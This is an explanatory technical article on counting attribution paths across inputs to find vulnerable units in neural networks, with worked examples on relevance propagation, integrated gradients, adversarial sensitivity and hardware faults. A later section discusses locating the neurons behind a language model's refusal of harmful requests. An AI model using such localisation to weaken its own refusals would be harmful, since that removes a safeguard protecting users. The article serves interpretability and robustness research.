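# Finding a neural network's vulnerable units by counting attribution paths across inputs

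## Attribution paths, path counts and what makes a unit vulnerable

Counting attribution paths ranks the internal parts of a neural network by how often they contribute to its outputs. For each input in a dataset, an attribution method traces the output back through the network and picks out the parts that contributed most to it. The next step is to count how many inputs each part was picked for. Researchers use these counts to look for weak places, such as parts worth shielding from hardware faults or parts through which a doctored image causes errors. The counting is simple, but it is much less clear whether it finds weak places, partly because people who write about "vulnerable" neurons mean at least three different things by the word.

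A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by learned weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple function, most often the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The number a component outputs for a particular input is its activation. A unit is whichever component the analyst chooses to score, which may be a single neuron, a channel of an image network (one filter's whole output map), an attention head in a language model, or a row of a weight matrix.

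### Scoring a unit on one input

The most active units for an input are not always the ones that matter most to the output. *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes a sheepdog photograph for which the most active neuron was one that detects balls. Attribution scores are meant to be a better guide because they estimate how much each unit contributed to the output. Two ways of computing them are very common in this literature.

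Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the output as a quantity to share out. The output number goes to the units of the last hidden layer, in proportion to what each of them fed into it. Each of those units passes its share back to the units that fed it, and so on down to the input. The share that unit *i* gets from unit *k* above it is

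$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of *i*, $w_{ik}$ is the weight of the connection, and $R_k$ is the relevance that *k* has already received. Adding up a unit's shares gives its relevance. Nothing gets lost on the way, so the relevances in every layer add up to the output. That bookkeeping is reassuring, but it proves little: Bach and colleagues themselves construct a rule that conserves the total perfectly and yet hands every pixel the same sign as the prediction, which is seldom a believable explanation.

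A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one number changes slightly, so it can miss a contribution that has already levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) show this in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with the function 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, even though only *x* moved the output. Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the path from a neutral baseline to the actual value, then multiplies it by the distance between them. From a baseline of 0 to *x* = 2, the gradient is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is how much the output rose.

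Sundararajan and colleagues scored input features such as pixels. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, apply the same idea to units inside the network, with zero activation as the baseline:

$$c_u = a_u \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \Phi(\alpha \mathbf{a})}{\partial a_u} \, d\alpha$$

Here $\mathbf{a}$ stands for all the activations in the unit's layer and $\Phi(\alpha \mathbf{a})$ for the output when every one of them is at a fraction α of its real value. The scores in a layer add up to the difference between the real output and the output with that whole layer at zero. (There is a trap in the vocabulary. The "path" in the integrated gradients literature is the line of values between the baseline and the input. It has nothing to do with a route through units.)

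An attribution depends on the method as well as the network. Suppose the output is the smaller of two numbers, and the first rises from 0 to 1 while the second rises from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, while the Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which the two could have changed, splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. Proofs show that integrated gradients is the only method with certain desirable properties, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof fixes the class of methods and the line of integration in advance.

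### From one path to a frequency

To get a path from the scores one needs a cut-off, a rule for which units are in and which are out. The path P(*x*) is the set of units, layer by layer, that the rule selects for input *x*. With N inputs, the path frequency of a unit *u* is the share of inputs whose path contains it:

$$f_u = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[u \in P(x_i)]$$

The bold 1 equals one when the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. In *NPC*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) compute this quantity as a "weight" for each neuron, within clusters of inputs that the network puts in the same class.

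This example uses a network small enough to work through by hand. It has units A, B and C in its first layer, D and E in its second, and a single output in its third. D computes A + B − C and E computes 2B, both followed by a ReLU. The output is D + E, and an output above 2.5 counts as "yes".

| Input | A, B, C | D, E | Output | Relevance of A, B, C | Path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 4, 1, 0 | 5, 2 | 7 | 4, 3, 0 | A, D |
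| x₂ | 1, 3, 0 | 4, 6 | 10 | 1, 9, 0 | B, E |
| x₃ | 3, 2, 0 | 5, 4 | 9 | 3, 6, 0 | B, D |
| x₄ | 2, 1, 0 | 3, 2 | 5 | 2, 3, 0 | B, D |

For x₁, the output of 7 splits into 5 for D and 2 for E. D passes 4 of its 5 back to A and 1 to B, and E passes its 2 to B, so A gets 4 and B gets 3. The cut-off in this example selects the highest-scoring units in each layer until their scores total more than half of the output, which is 3.5 for x₁. D alone meets this cut-off in the second layer, and A alone meets it in the first. (Integrated gradients would give the same scores, because no ReLU switches on or off between zero and these activations.) Over the four inputs, B and D each have a path frequency of ¾, A and E each have ¼, and C has 0. The output unit is in every path by construction, so its frequency is uninformative.

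### Where the idea comes from

Programmers counted the paths a program takes through its branches long before anyone counted paths in neural networks. In *Efficient Path Profiling*, Ball and Larus (1996) showed how to efficiently record how many times each complete path through a routine executes. Their test programs had millions of potential paths but executed an average of only 2,696. Compilers exploit this unevenness. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *From Profiling to Optimization* that rearranging code around the paths it takes often makes applications 5 to 30% faster. In *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019) say that path profiling inspired their "effective path", a set of critical neurons and connections for one image.

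The analogy with program paths helps explain the method but is a weak justification for it. A program executes only the statements on its route, whereas a standard feed-forward network computes every unit on every input, and some units seem to be left out only because the analyst applies a cut-off. More importantly, compiler writers care about frequent routes because programs spend most of their time on them, which doesn't imply that the bugs are there too. When Ball and Larus turn to testing, they are interested in the routes that the tests never executed.

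They also show that the number of times each part is used does not determine the number of times each route is taken. In their example, two runs of a program cross each link between blocks of code the same number of times, but one route executes 90 times in one run and 110 times in the other. The same is true of the small network above. Its paths were A–D once, B–E once and B–D twice, but replacing them with one A–E path and three B–D paths would leave every unit's frequency unchanged. A list of unit frequencies therefore omits which units worked together, and that information would matter if failures travel along particular combinations of units.

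### Why count, when one could just switch units off?

A more direct way to find out whether a network needs a unit is to disable it and see what happens, which is called ablation. *Dissecting the Black Box* (2026), a study of how a language model detects flaws in program code, uses two common forms of ablation, setting neurons to zero and replacing activations with their average over the dataset.

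In the small network, setting B to zero changes the outputs to 4, 1, 3 and 2, and two of the four answers flip to "no". Setting D to zero also flips two answers, while removing A, C or E flips none. A unit is critical if the network can't give its normal output without it. By this test, the critical units are B and D, which also ranked highest by path count.

Khakzar and colleagues note that exact ablation of all neurons takes a lot of computation, since every neuron needs its own run. A network with 10,000 units and a dataset of 10,000 inputs would need 100 million runs. Integrated gradients with 50 steps per input, the number they use, would need 500,000. Saving computation is still a reason to use attribution in much larger models. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) presents its attribution measure as an alternative to extensive ablation of all the neurons in GPT2-Large, a language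 model. *NEAT* (2025) notes that attribution can also take a lot of computation, because many methods need several passes per input and these add up at the level of neurons. It also explains why to look beyond a single input, since a neuron that matters for one sentence may not matter for a concept across many sentences.

### Three things "vulnerable" can mean

Some researchers study faults in memory chips, which can change a network's stored numbers. They call a part of the network vulnerable if the output fails when that part is damaged. *RAPID-DNN* (2026) measures the effect by injecting faults into one layer at a time, while the other layers run normally, and averaging the lost accuracy over 50 trials.

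Other research concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to cause a wrong answer. In *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019) feed a network pairs of images, one clean and one adversarial, and measure how much each neuron's output differs between the two. They call the neurons with the largest average difference vulnerable. These neurons pass the disturbance onward but are not themselves broken. *One Neuron to Fool Them All* (2020) uses a related measure for neurons just before the final layer, which is how far a single neuron's value would have to move before the predicted class changes.

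Vulnerability can also be defined using ordinary mistakes, made without an attacker or a broken chip. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee, 2023) counts how often each neuron is active when the network misclassifies an input and how often when it classifies one correctly, then combines the counts into a suspiciousness score borrowed from software debugging. A neuron is vulnerable in this sense if it is active in errors more often than its activity elsewhere would suggest. Such a neuron may be badly trained, or it may just respond to a kind of picture that is hard for the whole network.

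Three measurements as different as these have no reason to agree, and any of them can part company with criticality. Unit C in the small network has a path frequency of zero, and removing it changes nothing. But suppose a memory fault in C's own parameters pushes its activation up to 100. D drops to zero on every input, the outputs become 2, 6, 4 and 2, and half the answers are wrong. The same fault in B, one of the two most frequent units, does no harm at all, since it only pushes the outputs further into "yes". (All four inputs are "yes" cases. With some "no" cases in the dataset, B would look dangerous as well.)

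This example is artificial, but the fault in it is realistic. *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) studied attacks that flip a single bit in a network's memory, and found that the successful ones drastically increase the value of a parameter. The standard ablation sets a unit to zero, so it doesn't simulate this kind of fault.

### The inference behind the method

Using path frequency to find vulnerable units assumes both that units appearing often on attribution paths are important and that important units are vulnerable. These two assumptions need separate evidence.

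Xie and colleagues take the first step explicitly, writing that the larger a neuron's weight, the more critical it is. Their main support is an experiment in which they mask all the neurons on an input's path by setting them to zero. For one image classifier (VGG16, on the CIFAR-10 dataset) at one of their cut-offs, the path held 13.3% of the neurons in an average layer. Masking it changed every prediction, while masking all the other neurons changed 1.5%. This is strong evidence that the paths contain what the network's predictions depend on, but weaker evidence about any single neuron, because the experiment removes whole paths. A neuron could be on every path even if its neighbours can compensate for its loss. Conclusions about single neurons usually rest on an assumption that *Perturbation Probing* (2026) identifies in neuron-level attribution, that one neuron's importance does not change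 when another neuron changes too.

*One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) ranks a language model's neurons by adding up their integrated gradients scores over 200 prompts for each kind of risky behaviour. It then intervenes on the top-ranked neurons at a series of cut-offs to decide how many to keep, arguing that the ranking alone cannot determine this number.

Results from Zhang and colleagues partly support treating important neurons as vulnerable. They compared each neuron's sensitivity to adversarial images with its contribution to the wrong answer on those images. On CIFAR-10 the rank correlation averaged 0.428, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. When they reduced the most sensitive 10% of neurons to about 0.7 of their normal output, accuracy on clean images collapsed, whereas doing the same to an equal number of other neurons had little effect. Sensitive neurons therefore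 tend to be ones the network needs, but a correlation of 0.428 still allows for many important neurons that hardly react to an attack. The comparison also measured importance on adversarial images, so it is less direct evidence about path counts over clean images.

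## Defining failure and choosing the inputs

A path's frequency is the share of inputs on which it appears, so the choice of inputs largely determines what the count can find. That choice depends on which failure the analyst is studying. Attacks, ordinary mistakes and damaged memory chips need different inputs, and the counts for each need to be compared with counts from a different group of inputs without the failure.

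### Attacks

The natural inputs for studying adversarial examples are the clean and attacked pairs that Zhang and colleagues use, because the attack is the only difference between the two versions. Written as a formula, their sensitivity measure for a unit *u* over N pairs is

$$\sigma_u = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert a_u(x_i) - a_u(x_i') \rVert_1$$

Here $x_i'$ is the attacked version of $x_i$, and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences over the unit's whole output map (each unit here is a channel). The *k* units with the highest sensitivity in each layer form the list.

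This formula measures activations, which can change differently from attribution scores. Suppose an attack on x₄ in the small network from the previous section lowers B from 1 to 0.3, raises C from 0 to 0.5 and leaves A at 2. The output drops from 5 to 2.4 and the answer flips to "no". A's sensitivity is zero because its activation hasn't changed. Its relevance also stays at 2, but B's falls from 3 to 0.9, so the path switches from B–D to A–D. A is on the new path only because B contributes less, but comparing paths alone could wrongly suggest that the attack had changed A's activation.

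Sensitivity is also flawed, because it depends on the scale of a unit's activations. In a ReLU network, doubling a unit's activation and halving all its outgoing weights leaves every output unchanged. This doubles the unit's sensitivity but doesn't change its attribution score.

The choice of attack also affects which units appear vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues made 9,000 adversarial images for each of ten target classes (the classes the attack tries to make the network output) and listed the sensitive neurons for each target separately. The lists were very similar in the early layers but varied a lot in the late ones. A list of vulnerable late-layer units from attacks aimed at "cat" may therefore be a poor guide to attacks aimed at "truck".

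*Massif* (Das, Park and colleagues, 2020) is an interactive tool that compares a network's important neurons on clean and attacked images. It labels neurons "suppressed" if they are highly active only on the clean images, "emphasized" if they are highly active only on the attacked ones, and "shared" if they are highly active on both. In the paper's example, an attack makes a network classify giant pandas as armadillos, and the emphasized neurons include one that detects scales.

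Massif also varies the strength of the attack. It ranks a neuron as more vulnerable if a weaker attack is enough to change its activation greatly. This can reverse a ranking made at a single strength. For example, if neuron A's activation changes by 5 under both a weak and a strong attack, and neuron B's changes by 0 under the weak attack and 9 under the strong one, then ranking by the strong attack alone puts B first, but Massif's rule puts A first. The rule seems a sensible way to measure how little effort an attacker needs, but Das and colleagues illustrated it with an imaginary user and had not yet tested whether protecting the neurons it picks makes a network more robust.

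### Ordinary mistakes

A photograph that the network gets wrong has no ready-made counterpart to compare it with, but one can split a test set into failing inputs, which the network misclassifies, and passing inputs, which it gets right. *DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) adapted this design from software debugging. For every neuron, it counts how often the neuron was active and how often it was inactive, separately for passing and failing inputs. These four counts add up to the size of the test set.

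We need all four counts to tell whether a neuron's activity is related to the errors. A neuron that is active in 90 of 100 failures and 900 of 1,000 correct answers is active at the same rate in both, so its activity gives no reason to suspect it. Hashemifar and colleagues keep the same split but first use relevance scores to find the critical neurons for each input. They also point out that a misclassification does not necessarily mean there is a bug, since nobody expects a trained network to be right every time.

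With language models it is less obvious what counts as a failing input. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons associated with hallucinations, which are plausible answers that happen to be false. They sampled several answers to each of a set of trivia questions, assembled equal numbers of true and hallucinated answers, and trained a classifier to tell the two apart from the neurons' contributions. The classifier needed fewer than one neuron in a thousand. (This is a different way of scoring neurons from counting paths, but the choice of inputs is the same.)

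Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the exercise with a stricter definition of failure. They asked every question ten times and kept it only if all ten answers were right or all ten were wrong. This gives cleaner labels, but it discards every question the model gets right only some of the time, and those may be the failures people most want to fix.

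They also compared different kinds of questions. For Gemma 3 4B, they made separate lists of neurons using general trivia (10 neurons), biomedical questions (8) and web searches (4). The trivia list shared four neurons with the biomedical list and one with the web list, and no neuron was on all three. Yet a classifier trained on any one of the three question sets beat the baseline on the other two. A likely reason is that most of the selected neurons had close substitutes whose activity rose and fell with theirs, so the classifier could have picked either.

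### Hardware faults

A memory fault can occur while the network is processing any input, so the right inputs for studying it are typical ones, in roughly the proportions expected in use. The comparison is between the damaged and undamaged networks on the same inputs.

The proportions of "yes" and "no" inputs can decide which unit is the most vulnerable. In the small network, a fault that pushes C up to 100 turns half of the "yes" answers into "no". It can't change a "no" answer, because C only lowers the output. The same fault in B turns every "no" into "yes" and doesn't change the "yes" answers. If a share *p* of typical inputs are "yes" cases like the four in the table, then C's fault causes errors on *p*/2 of the inputs and B's on 1 − *p*. C's fault therefore causes more errors than B's only if more than two thirds of the inputs are "yes" cases.

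### What the comparison group removes

Counting paths only over failing inputs will mostly find units that serve every input. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) provide some good evidence of this in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* They tested several methods for locating the parts of a language model that make it refuse harmful requests. One of these, SafeNeuron, is close to a path count. It finds the most important neurons for each harmful request and keeps those that are consistently important across all the requests.

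Li and colleagues ran SafeNeuron on ten sets of 200 harmful requests each. They measured the overlap of the ten resulting lists of neurons as the number on all ten lists divided by the number on at least one. In four models the overlap was between 0.48 and 0.62, which looks like moderate agreement. They then ran the same method on harmless requests and deleted the neurons it found from each of the ten lists. The overlap fell to between 0.14 and 0.19.

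These figures give a minimum for how much of the agreement came from general-purpose neurons. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, deleting those neurons lowered the overlap from 0.62 to 0.16. Out of every 100 neurons on at least one list, 62 were originally on all ten, and the overlap can only fall to 0.16 if at least 55 of those 62 were deleted. For the other three models, the same arithmetic gives a minimum of about four fifths of the neurons on all ten lists. Most of the neurons on all ten lists were therefore ones that the model also uses for harmless requests.

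Deleting general-purpose units may go too far, though. A model has to understand a harmful request before it can refuse it, and it presumably uses many of the same neurons to understand harmless requests. If an attack works by disrupting that understanding, the shortened list will omit the neurons it exploits. A gentler option is to compare how often each unit appears on failing and passing paths. A unit on 95% of failing paths and 60% of passing paths would then stay on the list, but rank lower than it would on the 95% alone. For hardware faults, there is no reason to remove general-purpose units at all, since they are probably the ones most worth shielding.

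There is also evidence that such lists can be stable. *NeST* (2026) identifies safety neurons by contrasting harmful with harmless prompts, and reports an average overlap of 90.2% between lists from two different sets of harmful prompts. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because the harmless prompts were the same both times, which probably raised the overlap, and because the overlap of ten lists can't be higher than the overlap of any two of them.

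The source of the extra inputs also matters. Nine of the ten sets that Li and colleagues used with SafeNeuron came from a single source. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adding the last of those nine lowered the overlap (after the deletions) by only 3.3%, as if the lists were converging. When they instead added the set from the other source last, the overlap dropped by 23.7%. Repeating a count on fresh samples from one source can make a list look much more settled than it is.

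### The mix of inputs

Even with the failure and the comparison group fixed, the ranking depends on how many inputs of each kind the dataset contains. Suppose a dataset has 900 inputs of class A and 100 of class B (unrelated to units A and B). Unit *u* lies on half of the class A paths and on no class B paths. Unit *v* lies on a tenth of the class A paths and on every class B path.

| Unit | Class A paths | Class B paths | All 1,000 paths | Average of the two classes |
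|---|---|---|---|---|
| *u* | 450 (50%) | 0 (0%) | 450 (45%) | 25% |
| *v* | 90 (10%) | 100 (100%) | 190 (19%) | 55% |

The pooled count ranks *u* first by a wide margin, and the class average ranks *v* first by a wide margin. Both are cases of one formula,

$$f_u = \sum_c w_c \, f_{u,c}$$

where $f_{u,c}$ is the unit's path frequency within class *c* and the weights $w_c$ add up to one. Pooling sets the weights to 0.9 and 0.1, and averaging sets them to 0.5 each. The two units tie when class A has a weight of 5/7, or about 71%.

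Pooling is right if the question is how many inputs will pass through a unit when the network is in use, and if the dataset has the same mix as those inputs. If the real mix is known and different, the weights should match it instead. With 70% class A and 30% class B, for instance, *v* comes out slightly ahead, at 37% to 35%.

Averaging over classes is right if the classes matter equally, or if there are 900 inputs of one class and 100 of the other only because the first was easier to collect. If mistakes on one class are more serious, its weight can go up accordingly. But giving a rare class a large weight makes the average depend heavily on frequencies estimated from few inputs. With 10 inputs of class B, a single path more or less would move *v*'s average over the two classes by five percentage points.

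The mix can also distort a comparison between failing and passing inputs. Suppose the network gets 5% of class A and 45% of class B wrong, which makes 45 errors in each class. Suppose also that *v* is unrelated to the errors, so that within each class it is equally common on failing and passing paths. It will still be on 55% of all failing paths and only about 15% of all passing ones, because half of the failures are class B inputs. A suspiciousness score computed from the pooled counts would flag *v* as a likely fault. Comparing failing with passing inputs within each class, then averaging across classes, avoids this.

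Inputs also differ in ways less visible than their class labels. If most of the failing photographs were taken at night, the count will pick out units that respond to darkness. The remedy is again to compare the failing photographs with night photographs that the network got right.

### Same task, different words

Changing the mix of inputs can change the list even when the network does the same task on all of them. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* by holding the task fixed and varying only how common the words in the prompt were.

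The task was to copy a target word from earlier in the prompt. Each prompt had five random words, then the target, then ten distracting words, then the first five words again, after which the model should continue with the target. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from a single frequency band, ranging from rare to very common in the models' training text. The bands were matched for word length and used only lower-case words. A fifth condition mixed words from all four bands in their natural proportions.

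For each condition, Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted a circuit, a small set of connections between a model's components that is enough to do the task. Their method goes through the connections one by one, replaces each one's signal with the signal from a scrambled prompt, and removes the connection if the output barely changes. They did this three times per condition, with new words each time, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits.

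The circuits differed slightly by band. In every model, two circuits from the same band had, on average, a higher Jaccard index (shared connections divided by all connections in either) than two from different bands. But the gap was only 0.013 to 0.032, and most of the variation was unrelated to the bands. In the largest model, the index averaged 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands, so even two circuits from the same band shared well under half of their combined connections.

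These structural differences hardly affected what the circuits could do. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections that appeared in only one condition and added them to the core that all five conditions shared. Accuracy on the other conditions improved 81 to 97% as much as on the condition the connections came from. Without the core, these connections achieved nothing. Whole circuits transferred less evenly. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the more common words, while circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer words, apparently because these circuits were smaller.

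A null result like this could mean that the tests are too weak to detect a real difference. To check, the researchers trained small models to follow two separate rules, copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table, and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components. In these models, the same procedure found circuits with little overlap (0.211), and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. A smaller replication on grammar, where models chose between "is" and "are", again found that circuits from different bands transferred broadly.

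For anyone who counts paths, the most useful result is that a core of connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in the four models above 70 million parameters. Requiring connections to appear in all five was much too strict. In the largest model, that smaller core kept only about 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, probably because the model has several interchangeable routes and the extraction selects a different one each time.

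So the mix of inputs affects which parts are listed, and a difference between two lists is weak evidence that the network works differently on the two kinds of input. But the parts that appear in most runs can be the ones that produce the network's behavior. This is encouraging for path frequency, and it suggests requiring a path to appear on a majority of inputs rather than all of them.

The study examines connections, however, rather than counts of units. One attention head can have hundreds of outgoing connections, so two circuits with few connections in common may still run through the same heads. Keeping every outgoing connection of the components in the five-condition core raised accuracy in the largest model by 85 percentage points. Lists of units may therefore be more stable than lists of connections, but less informative about which signals matter.

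### Families of prompts

Sometimes the inputs fall into groups that use different paths. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt in a set of sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They then grouped the circuits by how much they overlapped.

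In GPT-2 Small, the circuits split cleanly into two families based on which of the two names came first. In Pythia-160M, they formed a larger number of small families based on the wording of the sentence, such as whether it began with "While" or "Then". An analyst could hardly have predicted which feature of the prompt would matter in each model.

A count pooled across these families may not describe any of them. Suppose the model uses heads P, Q and S on half of the prompts, and R, T and S on the other half. Then S has a path frequency of 1 and the other four heads have ½ each. A cut-off above ½ selects only S, and a lower one selects all five heads, but neither selection matches the set of heads used on any prompt. Counting separately within each family recovers both paths.

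Even S may not do the same thing in both halves. Franco and colleagues found that one attention head in GPT-2 Small, which copies the right name to the output, belongs to the circuits of both families but receives very different signals in each. When the name to copy comes second, the head picks it out through a signal that marks the second item in a pair, whereas when the name comes first, the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. An attack that corrupts the second-item signal might not affect the structural cues, and counting how often the head appears would not reveal this difference.

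Bayat Makou and colleagues object that Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit from one family also works on the prompts of another. Some of the families might therefore be like the frequency bands, different in structure but interchangeable in use. The contrasting signals at the name-copying head make that less likely for the two families in GPT-2 Small, but it remains a real possibility for the many small families in Pythia-160M. Franco and colleagues also traced only prompts that the model completed correctly, which limits what either kind of family can reveal about failure. To find the source of the model's mistakes, someone would also have to trace failing prompts and compare them with passing prompts from the same family.

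## Extracting a path for each input

The next step is to extract a path for each chosen input. Several methods do this, and they can select different units for the same input. Some can select units that were inactive on it. Researchers developed most of these methods between 2018 and 2021 on image classifiers that are long out of date. The measurements from that work are mainly of historical interest, but the reasons the methods disagree also apply to newer networks.

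### Keeping the answer with as few units as possible

One way to find the units behind an answer is to shut off as much of the network as possible without changing the answer. In 2018, Wang, Su and colleagues described a way to do this in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*. They attach a gate to each channel, which is a number that multiplies the channel's output. A gate of 0 shuts the channel off, a gate of 1 leaves it unchanged, and a higher value amplifies it. For each image, an algorithm searches for the gates that minimise

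$$-\sum_i p_i \log q_i + \gamma \sum_u \lambda_u, \qquad \lambda_u \ge 0$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities that the full and gated networks give to class *i*, and $\lambda_u$ is the gate on channel *u*. The first term is lowest when the gated network reproduces the original probabilities. The second penalizes every open gate, and γ (0.05 in the experiments) sets the size of the penalty.

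All gates start at 1. The algorithm updates them with 30 steps of gradient descent on the same image, keeping every gate between 0 and 10 and leaving the network's weights unchanged. It then picks the step with the lowest loss among those where the network still predicts its original top class. If there is no such step, the gates go back to 1 and the path is the whole network. The algorithm doesn't need the correct label, so it also works on images that the network misclassifies.

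On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the paths contained an average of 13.51% of the channels in VGG-16, or roughly 540 out of 4,000. Wang and colleagues compared this with two simpler schemes, which repeatedly removed the weakest 2% of the remaining channels until the top class changed, and which kept about 89%. The comparison somewhat favours the gates because they also retune the channels they keep, and a gate above 1 can make up for a channel that was removed.

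A better test is to switch off channels on the path in the original network. Switching off the 1% of path channels with the largest gates, about five channels per image, lowered accuracy by 33.84%. Switching off the whole path brought accuracy close to zero. Each image has its own path, so these results don't show that the network depends on the same five channels for every image.

*Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* also looks for the smallest set of neurons that preserves the prediction, but selects whole channels because a network can have millions of neurons.

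### Paths through inactive units

A set of units can preserve the answer without having produced it. For example, in the small network from the first section, D computes A + B − C and E computes 2B, each followed by a ReLU, and the output is D + E. On a new input, A is 4, B is 2 and C is 7. C makes D's sum negative, so the ReLU sets D to zero and the whole output of 4 comes from B through E.

| Units kept | A, B, C | D, E | Output |
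|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4, 2, 7 | 0, 4 | 4 |
| B and E | 0, 2, 0 | 0, 4 | 4 |
| A and D | 4, 0, 0 | 4, 0 | 4 |

Keeping only B and E preserves the output exactly, but so does keeping only A and D. The second set is wrong because D was inactive on this input and became active only because C was removed. Both sets have two units, so a search for the smallest set could return either one.

Khakzar and colleagues showed that this happens in real networks. They first built a pruning algorithm designed to go wrong. At each step, it estimates how much removing each unit would change the output, then removes the active unit with the smallest estimated effect. Ordinary pruning would remove inactive units first, since removing them changes nothing. This algorithm keeps them, so they can become active later. They ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images until 10% of the units were left. About 69%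 of the remaining units had been inactive in the original network.

They also tested Wang and colleagues' gates. When all gates started at 1, as in the original method, about 8% of the top tenth of units had been inactive. When the gates started at random values between 0 and 1, the paths matched the originally active units much less closely. Wang and colleagues had not discussed the starting value, but it seems to be a large part of why their paths made sense.

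The 69% shows how badly a path can go wrong while still preserving the output, but the 8% is a fairer measure of the gate method as people would use it. Even 8% is a problem for counting, because about one entry in twelve would go to a unit that was inactive on that input. These false entries may well be concentrated on particular units, which would do more harm than if they were scattered at random. If one unit usually holds another at zero, removing the first could activate the second on many images. In the small network, D could appear on many paths because C so often keeps it inactive.

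Deleting units whose original activation was zero from each path is only a partial fix. In the example, this deletes D but leaves A, which was active but contributed nothing to the output because its only connection was to D.

### Selecting by contribution

To fix this, Khakzar and colleagues propose scoring each unit's contribution in the intact network and keeping the units that score highest. They justify this with the Shapley value, which averages the effect of adding a unit to every possible combination of the other units in its layer. If a unit's activation is zero, adding it never changes anything, so its Shapley value is zero. Calculating the exact value would take far too long, so they use two approximations. One is integrated gradients, which takes 50 passes through the network. The other multiplies the unit's activation by its gradient, which takes only one pass but can miss contributions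 that have levelled off. Both multiply by the activation, so an inactive unit always scores zero. In the example, A also scores zero, and only B and E are left.

To compare what the different paths contain, they restricted the network to 2% of its units and generated an image that maximised its output for the class "fig". With paths selected by contribution, the image contained recognisable figs. With most of the pruned paths, it looked like noise, but again the paths found using gates that started at 1 did much better.

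Khakzar and colleagues also tested the paths quantitatively. They used the paths to find the most important pixels, removed those pixels from the images and retrained the network. The retrained network should do badly if the pixels mattered, so a lower area under the accuracy curve is better. On CIFAR-10, the area was 0.574 with integrated gradients on units, 0.741 with integrated gradients directly on pixels, and 0.584 with GradCAM, a well-known method that uses only the last convolutional layer. This is good evidence that the paths are related to the right parts of the image. It is weaker evidence about whether each unit belongs on the path, because the experiment removed pixels and not units.

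The method ranks all units in the network together, which can favour narrow layers because layers may have similar total scores but very different numbers of units. Suppose two layers both have a total score of 10, but one has 100 units and the other has 1,000. The average score is then 0.1 in the first layer and 0.01 in the second, so a single cut-off will probably select a much larger share of the first layer's units. A unit could therefore have a high path frequency just because its layer has few units.

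### The cumulative relevance rule

Selecting units separately in each layer avoids this problem. Xie and colleagues sort the units of a layer by relevance and keep the smallest set of units with positive relevance for which

$$\sum_{u \in s_l} R_u > \alpha \, \Phi(x)$$

where $s_l$ is the set kept in layer *l*, $\Phi(x)$ is the output for the predicted class, and α is the share of the output that the set has to exceed. The small network's path cut-off in the first section was this rule with α = 0.5.

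Suppose the output is 1 and a layer has five units with relevances of 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.08.

| α | Sum of the relevances kept | Units kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.80 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.12 = 0.92 | 4 |

The number of units kept depends on how evenly the relevance is spread. If 100 units had a relevance of 0.01 each, α = 0.7 would keep 71 of them. An input with evenly spread relevance therefore adds to the counts of many more units than an input whose relevance is concentrated in a few. Changing α can also change which units rank highest over the dataset.

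Hashemifar and colleagues use the same rule. They point out that tying the threshold to the output makes it easier to use one setting across inputs and networks, since a fixed threshold would be too strict for some and too lenient for others.

The rule needs no training and is fast. Extracting the paths of 1,000 images took Xie and colleagues from 2.6 seconds for a small network that recognises handwritten digits to about a minute for VGG16 on ImageNet photographs. An inactive unit can't enter a path, because its relevance is proportional to its activation.

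Path size varied a lot between networks. With α = 0.7, the average path contained 9.3% of the neurons in each layer of the digit network, but 41.1% in VGG16 trained on ten ImageNet classes. With α = 1, the VGG16 figure rose to 98.8%, and images from different classes had nearly identical paths (an average Jaccard index of 97.9%). Almost every unit would then have a path frequency near 1, so the ranking would be useless.

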